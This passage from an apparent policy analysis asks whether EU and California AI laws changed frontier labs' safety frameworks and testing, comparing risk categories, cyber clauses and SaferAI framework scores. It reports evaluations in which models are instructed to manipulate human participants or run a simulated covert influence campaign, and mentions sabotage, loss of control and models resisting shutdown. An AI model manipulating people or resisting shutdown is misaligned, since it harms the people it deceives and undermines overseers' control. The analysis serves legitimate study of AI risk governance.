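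This argument has some merit. An influence campaign needs many accounts and leaves traces that investigators can find, while a persuasion score from a laboratory is a poor guide to how people will vote. But monitoring comes too late to inform the release decision, and it can't track a model whose weights people have downloaded. According to METR, the Code also requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify. OpenAI's public document only summarises the company's framework for the EU, so the confidential version may contain the tiers.

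The first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The company added manipulation in the third version on 22 September 2025, ten weeks after the EU published the final Code, and used the Code's name for the risk, "harmful manipulation".

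The timing suggests that the law affected the testing, but *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) credits Google DeepMind's own research on how AI manipulates people and doesn't mention the Code. Both explanations could be true, since the company may have developed a test through its research and adopted it partly because of the Code.

A company representative told Axios that the new evaluations included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) has since described the method, which resembles an uplift study. Researchers record participants' views on a subject and then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group gets material without AI, another talks to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, and the third talks to a model without those instructions. The researchers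 then measure participants' attitudes again, check whether they act differently, and explain the experiment to them. They look at how often the model tries to manipulate people and how often it succeeds.

When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, it listed four risks: cyber offence, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. In July 2026, it described the same framework in almost the same sentence, but with "harmful manipulation" at the end. The company may have added this risk between the two dates, or the December announcement, which was about California's law, may have left it out because only the EU asks for it. Either way, the Code is more likely than California's law to be the reason the framework covers manipulation.

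Anthropic tests for the risk by having a model plan and run a covert influence operation in a simulation. InstantWiki's *The Claude Fable*, a machine-written summary and so a weak source, reports that Claude Mythos 5 used simulated social-media tools in the June test and fell short of the second tier of manipulation. By September, Mythos 5.1 had scored within the range of a threshold. Anthropic then found that Claude Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training was slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 and more capable than Opus 5.

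Anthropic therefore ran the test on at least three releases in under four months. Its models were also getting better at it, which would have been a good reason to test them even without a law. The company was already interested in the subject in 2024, when it published an experiment on whether arguments written by its models changed people's minds.

### What the comparison can support

Three of the four companies that signed the safety chapter cover manipulation, and Meta, which refused to sign, does not. This pattern is consistent with a legal effect, but it could easily arise by chance. If three of the five companies had covered manipulation for reasons unrelated to the Code, there would be a 40 per cent chance that Meta was one of the two that did not. xAI's framework is also evidence against a legal effect, because it left manipulation out even though it was published on 20 August 2025,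 after the EU's duties had begun.

A comparison within a single company is more convincing. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a voluntary framework and a legal compliance framework, which cover many of the same models at the same time. Both companies include manipulation only in the compliance framework. If better models or a change of priorities had made manipulation seem more urgent, it would probably appear in both documents. Conversely, automated research has a threshold in Anthropic's voluntary framework but is missing from the list of risks in its compliance framework.

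This is strong evidence that the Code led two companies to add manipulation to their documents, but the evidence that it changed their testing is weaker. Anthropic's simulated campaign is the best candidate for such a change, and Google DeepMind's experiments are a possible one. OpenAI's public documents suggest that a company can respond to a law by adding a risk to its framework without adding a test for it.

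Google DeepMind keeps everything in one document, so there is no second framework to compare. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, tentatively welcomes that decision. A single document is simpler for readers, but it makes the law's influence harder to isolate.

The wording of the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* provides a clue. The company requires another full assessment of an updated model only if the model has meaningful new abilities and these could "materially undermine the justification" for accepting its risks. The Code uses nearly the same words to define when a signatory must update its report on a model. The GovAI reviewer lists these checks among the changes in the new version, and thinks they make it easier to see how Google meets its regulatory obligations.

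The borrowed phrase is better evidence about testing than the new risk category because it governs when Google tests again. Google looks for such changes after a later round of training, and "may" also run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests. But it could have been doing much the same informally before April, and because the wording is "may", it does not have to run the lighter tests.

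### Frameworks written for California

Researchers can check SB 53 in a similar way, by seeing which frameworks repeat its definition of catastrophic risk and which follow its narrow clause on cyberattacks.

| Framework | Size of harm | Hacking that a person directs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 | California's figures, but for deaths only | Yes, in the lower two tiers |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Thresholds refer to harm "at severe scale" | Yes, as "uplift" with attacks |
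| Anthropic, December 2025 | Announcement names SB 53 but gives no figures | Yes, under cyber offence in general |

OpenAI follows the statute most closely. Its definition includes the phrases "foreseeable and material" and "single incident", and it places California's list of murder, assault, extortion and theft under loss of control. But it refers to more than 50 "fatalities", whereas the statute counts both deaths and serious injuries. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 200 would meet SB 53's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's figure. OpenAI gives that figure only as an example of severe harm, so it could still treat such an attack as covered.

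OpenAI's voluntary framework sets a much higher bar for severe harm than California's law does, at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's legal framework adopts the lower Californian figures in its opening definition, but its upper two tiers for biological and chemical weapons repeat almost word for word the April 2025 thresholds quoted in METR's survey. If the size of the harm decided what a company tested for, the lower figures should have produced lower thresholds.

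Under SB 53's cyber clause, a company could have stopped assessing how much its models help human hackers, but none of the three companies did so in their written policies. OpenAI's second tier covers "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", and Google DeepMind's threshold is also about uplift.

The published tests are harder to classify. Anthropic's September system card for Mythos 5.1 reports results on tests such as ExploitBench and Firefox 147, which measure a model's skill at attacking software. Anthropic has to infer from these scores how much the model would help a human attacker. It also tests how its models respond when someone asks for help with an attack, which SB 53's cyber clause gives it no reason to do. Without the extra safeguards used in Anthropic's products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

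EU rules are probably part of the reason. OpenAI's description of cyber offence closely follows the Code's, including the phrase "lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". A company that has to satisfy both laws with one document will tend to use the broader definition. California's narrow clause would matter more if the EU narrowed its definition or if a developer sold nothing in Europe. Another part of the reason is that companies were already testing whether their models could help hackers before either text existed.

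### Grading whole frameworks

A researcher could also score each framework before and after a law is enacted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* provides a possible baseline. Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The four groups of criteria carry equal weight, and a firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it.

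| Per cent | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 |
| Meta | 21 | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 |
| xAI | 16 | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| Median of all twelve | 18 | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 |
| Best score on every criterion | 54 | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 |

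The last row combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that matched the best promise on every criterion would therefore score three times the median. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24 per cent, and the researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write its framework.

These totals are too coarse to show whether a company has added a test. If the 65 criteria counted equally, raising one of them by 25 points would add only 25/65, or about 0.4 points, to a company's overall score. A company can also cover more risk areas than another and score lower. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four of the study's risk areas, including manipulation, but it scored 43 per cent for its coverage of known risks. OpenAI scored 63 per cent without covering manipulation, because it had divided the risks of autonomous models into finer categories.

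The researchers also graded Anthropic's voluntary policy instead of its compliance framework, which they considered less comprehensive. Anyone repeating the study to measure SB 53's effect will have to grade the legal documents too.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and the researchers compared the versions. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation in September but made other thresholds less exact. Its earlier version gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, while the new one referred only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

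Google DeepMind's framework would seem better to a researcher who counted the risks it covered but worse to one who looked for measurable thresholds. Both companies made these changes as the Code took effect and SB 53 neared passage. One would expect companies to use vaguer wording when their promises are about to become enforceable, but competition could also have led to it, and the researchers found no clear justification for the changes. Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why it had weakened its own policy in 2026.

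The study has limits that its authors acknowledge. They graded what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. Other graders also reach different rankings. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The choice of grading criteria is also open to dispute. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks.

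METR's survey records whether a policy contains an element but doesn't grade it. In December 2025, all twelve policies described safeguards for released models, nine set capability thresholds, and nine specified how often the company would run evaluations. Only seven committed the company to drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. xAI's policy lacked both this commitment and an evaluation frequency. The Code covers both and SB 53 requires neither, so if xAI's later frameworks include them, the Code would be a plausible reason.

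### The records that are missing

Nobody outside the companies can see how many hours staff spent on each test before and after a law, or which tests they dropped. The EU's AI Office and California receive more detail, but in confidence. Few companies publish what they changed and why when they revise a framework.

There are also almost no companies to compare the signatories with. Meta, the one company in the table that didn't sign, must still comply with the AI Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba might have served as a comparison group, but the SaferAI researchers found that neither had published a framework, so there is no earlier version to compare with a later one.

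New York's law won't add much evidence when it takes effect in January 2027, because it covers the same companies and harms as California's. The Illinois audits may be more informative. If auditors find that companies skip fewer promised tests in 2029 than in 2028, the audits would be a likely cause. If OpenAI adds a pre-release manipulation test to its legal framework and leaves its voluntary one unchanged, the Code will be the obvious explanation.

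Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for later policies. A drafter could also make it generate evidence of its own effect on testing by requiring each transparency report to state when the company first ran each test and which law or policy called for it. Companies already know both facts. Researchers could then tell new tests from relabeled old ones, although they would still have to rely on the company's account of why each test began.
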